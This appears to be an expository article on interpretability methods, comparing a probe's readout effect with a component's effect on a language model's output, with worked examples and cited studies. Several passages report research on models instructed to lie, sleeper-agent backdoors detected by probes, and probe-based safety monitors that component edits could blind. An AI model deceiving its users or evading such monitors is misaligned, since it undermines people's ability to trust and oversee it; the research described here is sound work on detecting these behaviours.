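# Judging component attributions of a concept direction: effect on the probe or effect on the model's output

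## Probes, directions and the components that write them

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe predicts some property of the text, such as whether a review is positive or whether a statement is true. Once trained, it is little more than a vector of weights, which defines a direction in the space of activations. Researchers often then look for the parts of the model that add information about the concept along that direction. The result is an attribution, a list of the model's parts with a score for each. Two common ways of testing such a list by experiment can give opposite results for the same part.

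A probe trained on true and false statements might return a low number, meaning "false", for the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada." A researcher traces that number back to a few attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another, then switches off one of these heads and runs the sentence again. If the probe's number shifts towards "true" but the model still answers "False" when asked about the statement, the result supports the claim that this head affects the probe's number. It doesn't support the claim that the model relies on this head to tell true from false.

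Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, gave Meta's LLaMA-2-70b-chat easy true/false questions, sometimes with an instruction to be honest and sometimes with an instruction to lie. They trained a probe on each attention head to predict whether the statement was true. In the earlier layers, many probes trained under the honest instruction also worked under the lying one. After about layer 23, many had accuracies far below chance under the lying instruction, as low as 10 percent, so they were in effect labeling true statements false and false statements true. In a separate experiment, the researchers copied head activations from honest runs into lying runs. Copying all the heads in layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2 percent to 63 percent. A search then reduced the set to 46 heads, 0.9 percent of the total. Copying only those gave 83 percent correct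 answers on the topic used for the search, but between 40 and 72 percent on five other topics.

The probes and the copying pointed to the same stretch of layers, which is encouraging. But the 46 heads were chosen because they changed the answer, without using probe readings, and a search scored by probe readings might have returned a different list.

### The residual stream and the probe direction

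Attribution of this kind depends on a property of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. At each token (a word or piece of a word) the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer contains a set of attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small feedforward network that works on one token at a time. Each takes the stream as input and adds its output back in. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, the activation h at any layer is therefore a plain sum:

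h = token embedding + outputs of all earlier attention heads + outputs of all earlier MLP layers

A token enters the model as a vector called its embedding. Components add to the residual stream and never overwrite it, so a later head can cancel an earlier head's output only by adding the opposite vector.

The components in an attribution are usually attention heads and MLP layers, but they can also be single neurons inside an MLP or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, which ideally corresponds to something a person can name. For example, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

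To train a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, saves the activation h at one chosen layer and token, and fits weights so that a weighted sum of the numbers in h predicts the label. Truth probes commonly take h from the final token. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so information from the whole input comes together at the final token, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains. The weight vector, scaled to length one, is the probe direction w. The probe readout, R = w · h, measures how far the activation lies along w. Comparing R with a threshold gives a verdict of "true" or "false", and accuracy on examples held back from training indicates how well the probe works.

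The method used to fit w matters for any later attribution. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared logistic regression, the standard method, with a much simpler one, which subtracts the average activation over false statements from the average over true ones. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the examples. When the truth direction is not at right angles to the direction of some unrelated feature, it tilts w to reduce interference from that feature. This helps classification but moves w off the truth direction. The difference of averages does not tilt this way if the unrelated feature varies independently of truth. In the LLaMA-2 models they tested, the two kinds of probe classified about equally well, but the difference-of-averages directions had more influence on the model's outputs. Two probes can therefore be equally accurate and still have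 different directions, so a list of heads drawn up for one may not hold for the other.

### Attribution, ablation and patching

An attribution scores each component for its contribution to a chosen quantity. When the quantity is R, a first version takes very little compute, because a dot product with the sum above splits into one term per component. *HeadScore*, the method in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), similarly divides a linear probe's decision among individual attention heads. Heads that push the probe towards the relation it predicted get positive scores, and heads that push it away get negative scores. The same method works on the model's output. A model gives every possible next token a score, called its logit, and Ferrando and colleagues describe how to split a logit among components by taking the dot product of each component's output with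 a vector that belongs to the token.

All of this is arithmetic on a single run of the model, so researchers have to intervene to learn what would have happened without the component.

One way is ablation, which removes something. The researcher can set a head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and let the rest of the model carry on. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes a search of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads. The search zeroes heads to find the one whose loss does most harm to the model's ability to lie, then looks for the second head that does most harm together with the first, and so on. A few heads in layers 13 and 15 turned out to matter a great deal and most heads hardly at all. Zeroing is a blunt tool, though. Ferrando and colleagues warn that it can push the model away from the activations it normally produces, in which case some of the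 damage may come from the strangeness of the input to later layers. Ablation can also target a direction instead of a component. Subtracting (w · h)w from h leaves an activation with no extent along w, so that the original probe reads zero. (*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting one direction does not test whether a model needs the concept.)

The other way is activation patching, the copying method that Campbell and colleagues used. It replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another and measures the change. Marks and Tegmark used it to decide where to put their probes. They paired the Chicago sentence with a true one, "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and saved the residual stream from the true version at every token and layer. They then ran the false version repeatedly, swapping in one saved vector each time, and recorded how far the model's output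 shifted between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Swaps had an effect in three places: over the name of the city, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. They guessed that the vectors over the end of the statement held its truth value, and trained their probes there.

Under any intervention, a researcher can measure both the change in R (the readout effect) and the change in the model's output (the output effect).

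### Why anyone attributes a concept direction

Sometimes the aim is to explain how the model computes the concept. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic remark and then continues "The platform...". The model may well predict the harmless word "removed". Attributing that word traces how the model arrived at it, but need not show how the model registered the toxicity. Palit and colleagues therefore attribute the probe's score rather than the next word.

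Others want to change the model's behaviour, so editing a head that affects the probe but not the answer doesn't help them. *COMPASS* (2026) finds a direction that separates a model's correct attempts at a problem from its incorrect ones, identifies the heads through which this direction affects the answer, and steers only those heads along it. The method is based on the observation that a probe can read properties such as truthfulness from many heads, but only a few of these heads change the answer when edited.

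A third group runs probes as monitors and has different priorities. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is about probes fit for use alongside Google's Gemini models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear probe told triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99 percent (the chance that the probe ranks a triggered input above an ordinary one). The survey notes that a safety filter has to detect the danger but can do so without explaining it. The filter's operator still has reason to want an attribution, because changing a component that the probe's reading depends on could stop the probe from detecting the danger, even if that component has no effect on the model's answers.

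### Decodable and used

A concept is decodable from a model's activations if a probe can read it from them. It is used if changing it alone changes the model's output on some stated set of inputs. A concept can be decodable without being used. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information, which an earlier stage of processing left in the activations and no later stage uses.

A high probe score shows that information can be extracted from a network's activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information. Researchers took some years to separate the two. Probing spread through language research in the second half of the 2010s, and the survey describes studies, mostly between 2016 and 2019, that catalogued what probes could extract, including parts of speech, semantic roles and sentence length.

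The first doubt was that the probe might have learned the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. These labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored about the same on the real task (97.3 percent) but reached 92.8 percent on the random one. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the linear probe was more selective on the second, which suggests that the first layer's small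 lead came from easier access to the identity of the word.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to chains of reasoning, where a probe might succeed only by detecting a state's position in the chain. But a control task can only test the claim that a concept is decodable. Even a perfectly selective probe may detect something that the rest of the model does not use.

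*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) addressed that question directly by deleting what the probe had found and observing how the model's behavior changed. The model was BERT, which predicts words from the surrounding text. The procedure trains a linear classifier for a property, projects the classifier's directions out of the activations, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's word-prediction layer then receives the cleaned activations. As a control, Elazar and colleagues deleted an equal number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly.

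| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest-label guess) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

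Deleting part of speech lowered the model's score by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by fewer than 5, which is clear evidence that the model uses part of speech. There is equally clear evidence that it does not rely on phrase boundaries, since a probe detects them far better than chance but deleting them did no harm. The top row shows the largest drop but is the weakest evidence, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions and removing almost any 738 of them ruins the model. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion.

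The negative result covers only one layer and one condition, in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. This is why the definition of "used" mentions a stated set of inputs. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases end lowered word accuracy by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, and deleting it at a middle layer mattered more than deleting it at the last one. Elazar and colleagues caution that their method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and may also remove correlated properties.

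*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a probe that detects truth perfectly at several layers of Gemma-2-9B, but adds that this does not establish that the model causally uses that information.

Amnesic probing deletes a property from the whole activation, so it can show that the model relies on the property but not which component supplied it. To test components, a researcher has to remove a few at a time and measure the effect on both the probe and the model's output. Tiwari and colleagues ablate sets of features for a truth probe and record how far each ablation shifts the probe's readout and how often it flips the model's answer between "True" and "False".

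## The effect on the probe and the effect on the output

Removing a component changes the activation at the probed layer from h to h + Δh. Because the probe readout is a dot product, the readout effect depends only on w and Δh:

readout effect = w · (h + Δh) − w · h = w · Δh

The output effect, ΔM, is the change in a number M that the researcher computes from the model's own output. For a truth probe, Tiwari and colleagues take M to be the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", so M is positive when the model favours "True". They count an answer as flipped when M changes sign. Counting flips is easy to understand but loses information, because an ablation can move M most of the way to zero without changing its sign. Ablating 16 features flipped answers in other categories of statement but none in two of the twelve, one of which was about classes of animals. They suggest that M was too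 far from zero in those two categories for a small ablation to change its sign. M itself is therefore better than the number of flips for comparison with R.

The sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable, because the effect on the output is in logits and the effect on the probe is in the units of the activations. Those units are partly arbitrary because, as Mazaheri (2026) points out in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, for any network there is another that computes the same function with the residual stream at a given layer multiplied by some constant. Doubling the stream in this way would double every readout effect at that layer and leave every output effect unchanged. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the toxicity probe's score was about 102.5 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 0.43 in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, so a fall of half a point would be trivial in Gemma but enormous in Llama. Comparing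 rankings or shares of a total avoids the problem.

### Splitting the output effect

The gradient connects the two measures. Write g for the gradient of M with respect to h, a vector that gives, for each coordinate of h, how fast M changes as that coordinate increases. For a small enough change in the activation,

ΔM ≈ g · Δh

Now split Δh into a part along the probe direction and a part at right angles to it. Since w has length one, the part along it is (w · Δh)w. Calling the rest Δh⊥ gives

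ΔM ≈ (g · w)(w · Δh) + g · Δh⊥

The first term, the effect through the direction, is the readout effect multiplied by g · w, which measures how strongly the output responds to movement along w. The second term is the effect on the output through other directions.

On any one input, g · w is the same number for every component, so ranking components by their effect through the direction gives the same order as ranking them by readout effect (or the reverse order, if g · w is negative). A readout attribution therefore ranks this part of the output effect correctly, and any other disagreement about the order on that input must come from the second term. The two orders can differ when effects are averaged over many inputs, because g, and with it g · w, changes from one input to the next.

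The first term also avoids the problem of units, because doubling the residual stream doubles w · Δh and halves g · w, so their product stays the same.

When a change is too large for the gradient to describe, a researcher can measure the effect along w exactly. They add only (w · Δh)w, the component's change along w, to the original activation, run the rest of the model, and record how much M changes.

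### An example with three components

Suppose activations have two coordinates and three components write to them. A writes (3, 0), B writes (1, 2) and C writes (0, 2), so h = (4, 4). The probe direction is w = (1, 0), which makes the readout 4, and the gradient is g = (0.2, 1).

Removing a component subtracts its write from h, so the changes in this example are negative. Contributions, the amounts lost on removal, are easier to list. B contributes w · (1, 2) = 1 to the readout and g · (1, 2) = 0.2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.2 to the output. Since g · w = 0.2, only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 of that 2.2 goes through the direction.

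| Component | Write | Contribution to readout | Contribution to output | Through the direction | Off the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| C | (0, 2) | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total | (4, 4) | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

The components rank A, B, C by their effect on the probe's readout and B, C, A by their effect on the output. C has no effect on the readout but contributes more than three times as much to the output as A does. Both rankings are correct. A supplies most of the readout, but the output is five times as sensitive to the second coordinate as to the first.

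If the gradient is instead g = (0, 1) and everything else stays the same, the readout contributions are still 3, 1 and 0, but the output contributions become 0, 2 and 2. A supplies three quarters of the readout but none of the output. No component affects the output through the direction, because g · w is zero. The probe is as accurate as before, since its training doesn't involve g. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar result in a Gemma model, where a direction tracks whether a prompt presents an earlier gain or loss as realised but does not reliably control the model's choices about risk.

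The split also depends on which probe the researcher uses. With the original gradient and a tilted probe direction, w = (0.8, 0.6), A contributes 2.4 to the readout and g · w is 0.76. A's effect through the direction is then about 1.82, about three times its total output effect of 0.6. The remainder is −1.22, because the part of A's write that lies off this new direction pushes the output the other way. A component can therefore have a large effect through the direction but a small effect on the output.

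The two rankings are certain to agree if w points the same way as g. A researcher can arrange this in one place, the end of the network, where a token's logit is a dot product with the normalised final activation. Splitting that logit among components is therefore a readout attribution in which the readout is the output. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes this method as direct logit attribution. The rankings are not guaranteed to agree for a probe in the middle of the network.

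### How far to trust the gradient

Multiplying a gradient by a change in activation is already common practice and is called attribution patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains that the method takes two forward passes, one on an original prompt and one on an altered prompt, and one backward pass to compute the gradients. These three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every patch, whereas ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for each. *AtP* (2024) uses this method because exact measurement can require too much compute when a model has billions of units to test.

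The estimate assumes that M changes linearly between h and h + Δh, which is generally not true. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the error as the true effect minus the estimate and analyses it using the higher-order terms that the gradient leaves out. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80 percent of the error in GPT-2 to only four components. Errors on one set of prompts strongly predicted errors on another, so a researcher can use a small sample to find the components with the largest errors, then measure their effects exactly.

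Attention is one reason a gradient can fail to predict the effect of an ablation. An attention head turns scores for earlier tokens into weights that add up to one. When a token's weight is close to zero, a small change in its score barely alters the weight, so the gradient is also close to zero. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that a small weight α becomes large only once the score has changed by about log(1/α), which is nearly 7 for a weight of 0.001. An ablation big enough to change the score that much could completely redirect the head's attention, and the gradient would barely reflect this.

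The readout effect has no such error, because R is linear in h and w · Δh is therefore exact for any Δh. For the output effect, g · Δh is useful for understanding where an effect goes and choosing which components to test, but the final judgment should rest on the measured ΔM.

A gradient can also mislead if the researcher doesn't multiply it by the feature's activation. Tiwari and colleagues rank sparse-autoencoder features by the average size of the gradient of M with respect to each feature's activation. This measures how much the output would respond if the feature became more active. A feature that is almost always off can therefore rank highly even though removing it changes almost nothing. Their ranking by alignment with the probe also ignores activation. Feature i adds its activation fᵢ times a direction dᵢ, so it contributes fᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the readout, but the ranking uses only the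 size of w · dᵢ. Ablating 16 features chosen by a method that took activations into account shifted the readout by 0.40 in relative terms, compared with 0.16 for the 16 best-aligned features.

### Why a readout test of a direct attribution is almost sure to pass

Suppose a researcher credits each component with its direct share of the readout R, w · c, where c is the vector the component writes. The researcher then checks the result by removing the top component and keeping the others fixed. R is the sum of the shares, so it must fall by the predicted amount, and observing this drop is not experimental confirmation of the attribution.

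In the three-component example, the attribution gives A a share of 3, and removing A lowers the readout by the same amount, from 4 to 1. This check would also succeed for a probe trained on random labels or for a random direction, so passing it is no evidence that the attribution reveals anything about the concept.

Ablating sparse-autoencoder features at the probed layer itself is an example of this. Tiwari and colleagues subtract each chosen feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from h at the layer where the probe sits, so the readout must change by −fᵢ(w · dᵢ) for each feature. The autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the activations doesn't affect this, because the part it fails to capture stays in h. They found that features chosen for alignment with the probe moved its readout more than the features shared with their gradient ranking did, and they describe this result "as expected".

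Normalisation can make the prediction fail. Models rescale activations before most steps, and a probe may work on the rescaled version. A common method, RMSNorm, divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is proportional to its length. Suppose the probe in the example works on h divided by its length. The readout is then 4/5.66, or about 0.71, and A's share is 3/5.66, or 0.53. Removing A leaves (1, 4) and a readout of 0.24, so the readout falls by 0.46 rather than 0.53. C writes nothing along w, so its share is zero, but removing it shortens the activation and raises the readout from 0.71 to 0.89.

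The prediction can also fail if removing a component changes the outputs of components between it and the probe. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, separates a head's effect on the logits into the part its output contributes directly and the part that passes through later computation. The same separation applies to a probe if we count only the layers up to the probe. If B comes after A, and removing A changes B's output from (1, 2) to (3, 2), the readout falls by 1 instead of the predicted 3.

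A readout test is therefore worth running when the researcher lets the intervening components respond, because the attribution can then fail it. Palit and colleagues ran tests of this kind. For each prompt they traced two sets of features, one leading to the probe's score and one leading to the next word's logit. The features come from transcoders, which are networks like sparse autoencoders that reproduce what an MLP layer computes. They then ablated the features that appeared only in the probe's set. This lowered the toxicity score in Gemma-2-2B by more than half, but the score of the truth probe at layer 1 of Llama-3.2-1B stayed at about 0.11. Palit and colleagues describe the results as consistent across both models, but the attribution for that truth probe failed the readout test.

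### HeadScore

HeadScore shows how much an attribution can reveal without any intervention. Popovič and Färber developed it in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* to study how models recall relations between named things, such as a person and their child or a bridge and the river it crosses. They give a model a text with the names blanked out and ask it to fill them in. One text describes a woman who is married to the Bollywood actor Jackie Shroff and is the mother of Tiger Shroff. They use the probe to identify the relation at the token just before the model writes the second name.

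Popovič and Färber build the probe's input from the vector that each head adds to the residual stream at that token, rather than from the activation at a single layer. For each relation, they select the 3,000 coordinates of these vectors that best separate its examples from the others. A linear probe trained on the selected coordinates scores every relation and predicts the one with the highest score.

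To attribute a prediction, they take the probe's weights for the predicted relation and subtract a weighted average of its weights for the other relations, in which the closest competitors count most. This gives one contrast weight, ΔW, for each coordinate. A head's score is the sum over the coordinates x that belong to it:

HeadScore = sum of ΔW × x

If a head has two selected coordinates with values 0.5 and −0.2, and their contrast weights are 2 and 1, its HeadScore is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8.

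Apart from a constant, the HeadScores of all the heads add up to the predicted relation's lead over the weighted average of its competitors. If the competitors' weights stay fixed, deleting one head's coordinates from the probe's input must lower that lead by the head's HeadScore, so an ablation of this sort would have passed automatically. Switching the head off inside the model would be a real test, because it would change the input to heads in later layers, whose coordinates the probe also uses.

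Popovič and Färber give evidence about the probes but report neither kind of ablation. In tests with five relations and five training examples of each, probes on separate head contributions reached 90 to 91 percent accuracy across four models, while probes on the combined attention output reached 75 to 87 percent. With sixteen relations, the results varied widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 99 percent for the constellation a star belongs to and 40 percent for "part of".

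They then looked for a link between these differences and HeadScore. For each relation, they counted how many heads it took to reach 95 percent of the total absolute HeadScore. Relations that needed fewer heads tended to have more precise probes. They also divided the scores among the words of the text to see whether the probes were merely picking up keywords. Only 5 to 8 percent of errors fitted that explanation.

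They acknowledge that all of this is correlational and that the scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's internal computation. One would have to ablate a head and measure the logit of the name to test whether the model needs that head to produce "Tiger Shroff".

### What the readout effect leaves out

A component can affect the output without affecting the probe in three ways.

The simplest way for a component to affect the output without affecting the probe is to come after the probed layer. A probe at layer 20 reads an activation computed before layer 21 runs, so ablating a head in layer 21 or later has a readout effect of exactly zero, even if it changes the answer.

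Components before the probed layer can act at other token positions. Everything they pass on to later layers has to go through the residual stream at the probed layer, but it can do so at any token, and the probe usually sits at one. The full first-order formula adds up the contributions from every position t:

ΔM ≈ g₁ · Δh₁ + g₂ · Δh₂ + ... + gₜ · Δhₜ

The readout effect involves only one of these changes. Mazaheri measured how much can pass through other token positions. Mazaheri gave Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B a passage and a table pairing languages with arbitrary symbols, and asked for the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri then copied in activations from a run on a passage in a different language and counted how often the model switched to that language's symbol. When the copying covered twelve token positions, the model chose this symbol 34 percentage points more often than the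 average of the other wrong answers. When it covered only the final token, the difference was 2.5 points, which is within the noise. Copying the final token did move the model's margin towards the new symbol, but not enough to change its choice.

The last route, the g · Δh⊥ term, is through directions other than w at the same layer and token. Mazaheri also measured this, using a direction calculated for each language from the model's weights and average gradients instead of a trained probe. Deleting that one direction from activations with 5,120 dimensions removed between 19 and 46 percent of the switches to the other language's symbol. Deleting a random direction, scaled to remove the same amount of activation, made no real difference. This is good evidence that the model uses the calculated direction, but at least half of the effect remained, and Mazaheri did not identify what accounted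 for it.

### Four possible results

Measuring both effects for a component gives one of four results.

| | Large output effect | Small output effect |
|---|---|---|
| Large readout effect | The component affects both the probe and the output, though perhaps by separate routes | The component supplies the probe's reading, but the output hardly depends on it on these inputs |
| Small readout effect | The component affects the output by a route that the probe does not register | There is no sign that either depends on the component |

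A component can have large effects on both the probe and the output even if little of its effect on the output goes through the concept direction. Component B, for example, contributes 1 to the readout and 2.2 to the output, but only 0.2 of the 2.2 goes through the direction. Showing that a component influences the output by way of the concept therefore requires measuring the effect through the direction separately.

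A component can have a large readout effect and a small output effect, as A does when g = (0, 1). Movement along w may not affect the model's output on these inputs. Alternatively, the rest of the component's write may cancel its effect through the direction, as with the tilted probe, or later components may compensate for the loss.

C shows the reverse, a small readout effect with a large output effect. Such a component might do something unrelated to the concept, such as preparing the format of the answer, or it might carry the concept in a form that this probe was not trained to detect. The two measurements alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

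Palit and colleagues found three of the four results for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the features traced only from the probe cut the probe's score by 61 points and never changed the next word. Ablating the features traced only from the next word cut the score by less than a point and changed the next word every time. Ablating the features found in both traces cut the score by 66 points and changed the next word in 38 percent of cases.

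A component may still matter even if both effects are small. When two heads do the same job, removing either one alone can have little effect because the other remains. Judging whether an effect is small also requires a baseline, such as a matched random control. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated random sets of 16 features, the readout shifted by 0.002 in relative terms and 0.8 percent of answers changed.

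## Directions that can be decoded but are not used

Sometimes a component changes the probe readout but not the output because it writes along a direction that the model does not use. A probe may be able to decode such a direction for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same direction. The probe may read one signal while the model uses a correlated one. The information may have come from the input and stayed in the residual stream, even though no later component uses it. An earlier layer may already have used it. Or the activation may have so many coordinates that a linear probe can read almost anything from it.

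### What sets the probe direction

Training a probe involves activations and labels but not the model's output. For a probe fitted by least squares, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, give the direction as

w ∝ Σ⁻¹c

Here Σ describes how the activations vary and c describes how each coordinate varies with the label. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to coordinates where the label stands out from other variation. The direction that matters most to the output depends instead on the gradient g. For small changes, it is the unit vector u that maximizes the average of (g · u)² over many inputs.

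Only the first calculation uses the label, and only the second uses the gradient. Fadnavis and colleagues argue that deep networks therefore have no structural reason to make the two directions coincide. They may still coincide in some cases. For example, the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark found did influence the model's output.

The probe direction w can be far from g, the direction that affects the output. Suppose a label z is either 1 or −1, and two coordinates of the activation both carry it. The first is z plus noise with variance 0.1, and the second is z plus noise with variance 1. The output depends only on the second coordinate, so g = (0, 1). A least-squares probe weights the first coordinate 10 times as heavily as the second, which gives w ≈ (0.995, 0.100). The probe classifies very well, but it relies almost entirely on a coordinate that has no effect on the output. For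 inputs with z = 1, the average activation is (1, 1), and deleting w from it lowers the output by only 11 percent.

The difference between the two class averages points along (0.707, 0.707) instead, and deleting that direction lowers the average output to zero. The model in this example does use the concept, so the weak result for the first probe comes from how the researcher fitted it.

Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, reported a real case of this kind in GPT-J-6B on the Alignment Forum. The model has 28 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations. Fabien took pairs of sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", and swapped only the part of their activations along a candidate gender direction. If that direction captures all the information the model uses to tell the sentences apart, the swap should change each prediction to fit the other sentence.

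The direction from an ordinary classifier failed this test. It did almost as badly as a crude alternative, the difference between the vectors the model uses to output "she" and "he". RLACE, a method that finds the direction whose removal leaves classifiers unable to separate the two classes, worked relatively well and also carried over to harder sentences and, to some extent, to French. GPT-J therefore seems to have a usable gender direction that the classifier missed.

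Fabien also used gradient descent to search for the direction that made the swap succeed. This direction slightly outperformed RLACE, which is unsurprising because it was optimised on the same kind of test. But it also did better when Fabien deleted the directions instead of swapping along them. As a control, Fabien checked how the gender directions affected prompts about American politics and about true and false facts.

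In a later note, Fabien was less confident. The optimised direction worked much worse on automatically generated sentence pairs, whereas ablating the difference of averages still worked reasonably well. Deleting the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks. Ordinary probes had done better in GPT-2 than in GPT-J. The post is good evidence that a classifier can miss a direction the model uses, but not of how often this happens.

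### Information inherited from the input

Fadnavis and colleagues studied questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" They trained probes to read the day of the year from the activations. The probes predicted its sine and cosine, which places the days on a circle so that 31 December is next to 1 January. In Gemma 2 2B, the best probe accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in these values (R² = 0.996).

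They also trained date probes on Pythia 1.4B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. R² was already 0.956 at step 0, when the weights were still random, and reached 0.998 by the end of training. The untrained network could not have learned to calculate durations, so a high R² is not evidence that a model calculates them.

Month names probably explain much of the probe's accuracy. A probe that identified only the month and always predicted its midpoint would reach an R² of about 0.977. Even in an untrained network, each word has its own embedding, and the residual stream carries that embedding forward.

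Fadnavis and colleagues tested whether the trained Gemma model used the probe's two directions, one for the sine and one for the cosine. They deleted both after the second of the model's 26 layers, where the probe's R² was 0.981. Accuracy on the duration questions fell from 42 percent to 41.0 percent. When they instead deleted random pairs of directions, one pair at a time, accuracy averaged 41.8 percent over 25 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.98 points. Deleting the probe's directions therefore lowered accuracy no more than deleting random ones plausibly could.

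This comparison is fairer than one between the paper's most prominent numbers. Its headline loss of 0.6 points comes from a separate run, in which accuracy fell from 39.5 to 38.9 percent. The loss of 0.04 points for random directions is an average over sets of four directions, not two. Comparing 0.6 with 0.04 would make the loss from the probe's directions look fifteen times as large as the loss from random ones, which the matched test doesn't support.

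Fadnavis and colleagues then searched for the four directions whose removal would do the most harm. Deleting these reduced accuracy to zero, and they conclude that the model uses them to compute durations. This conclusion is less secure than the result for the probe, because none of the model's answers began with a whole number after the deletion, so the four directions may be needed to give any numerical answer. In support of the conclusion, the loss on duration questions was 12.6 times the average loss on 240 prompts unrelated to calendars.

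The result for the probe is also limited, because the intervention edits the residual stream at only one token position, just before the answer, and very early in the network. Later attention heads can still get the dates from the words that spell them out. The date information at that position may therefore be unnecessary even if the model uses a similar representation elsewhere.

A probe can also score well just because the prompts it separates use different words. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that handles text and images, to tell apart the prompts of two text-only tasks. One task, called navigate, asks whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point, and the other asks for the value of a logical expression. The probe was 100 percent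 accurate at all 32 layers of the model, because words such as "left" and "forward" appear in one task and "True" and "False" in the other. Since the score is the same at every layer, it doesn't show which layers the model uses to solve the tasks.

The effects of ablation were much more local. Zhang and colleagues calculated a direction from the difference between the average embeddings of text tokens and image tokens, then deleted it at one layer at a time. Deleting it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigate by 27.6 points but raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. Navigate accuracy also fell by 20.8 points at layer 6 and 21.2 at layer 7, but by no more than 6.0 at any of layers 0 to 4. In a separate run, deleting the direction at layer 20 had no harmful effect.

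A probe restricted to this single direction could tell the tasks apart over a much wider range of layers. Its accuracy was 100 percent at layer 5, where the direction also affected the model's output. It still averaged 98 percent over layers 7 to 15, and fell to an average of 68 percent only in the second half of the network.

Zhang and colleagues trained similar probes on 22 random directions, and the accuracy of the text–image direction was never more than about 1.5 standard deviations above theirs. Random directions could evidently distinguish the tasks quite well too. However, none of 101 random directions matched the effect of the deletion, and neither did any of 20 random directions scaled to remove the same amount of activation.

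The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Navigate questions have yes-or-no answers, yet Chameleon's accuracy was 42.0 percent before the deletion at layer 5 and about 14 percent after it. A model that could no longer track direction but still answered yes or no should score near 50 percent, so some of the drop probably comes from invalid answers. In the run that included layer 20, the same deletion lowered accuracy by 13.2 points, less than half the drop in the first run.

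Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model for text and images. Deleting its text–image direction at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points. Yet a probe on that direction separated navigate prompts from logical ones with only 54 percent accuracy, against an average of 82.5 percent for probes on random directions, so selecting directions by probe accuracy would have missed it.

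### Room in a large space

The number of coordinates in an activation helps to explain why probes can read so much from it. Gemma's activations have 2,304 coordinates, while a year has 365 days. If the average activations for the 365 dates are linearly independent, a linear probe can fit any 365 numbers assigned to them. Testing the probe on dates left out of training guards against pure memorisation, but a probe could still pass by relying on the name of the month.

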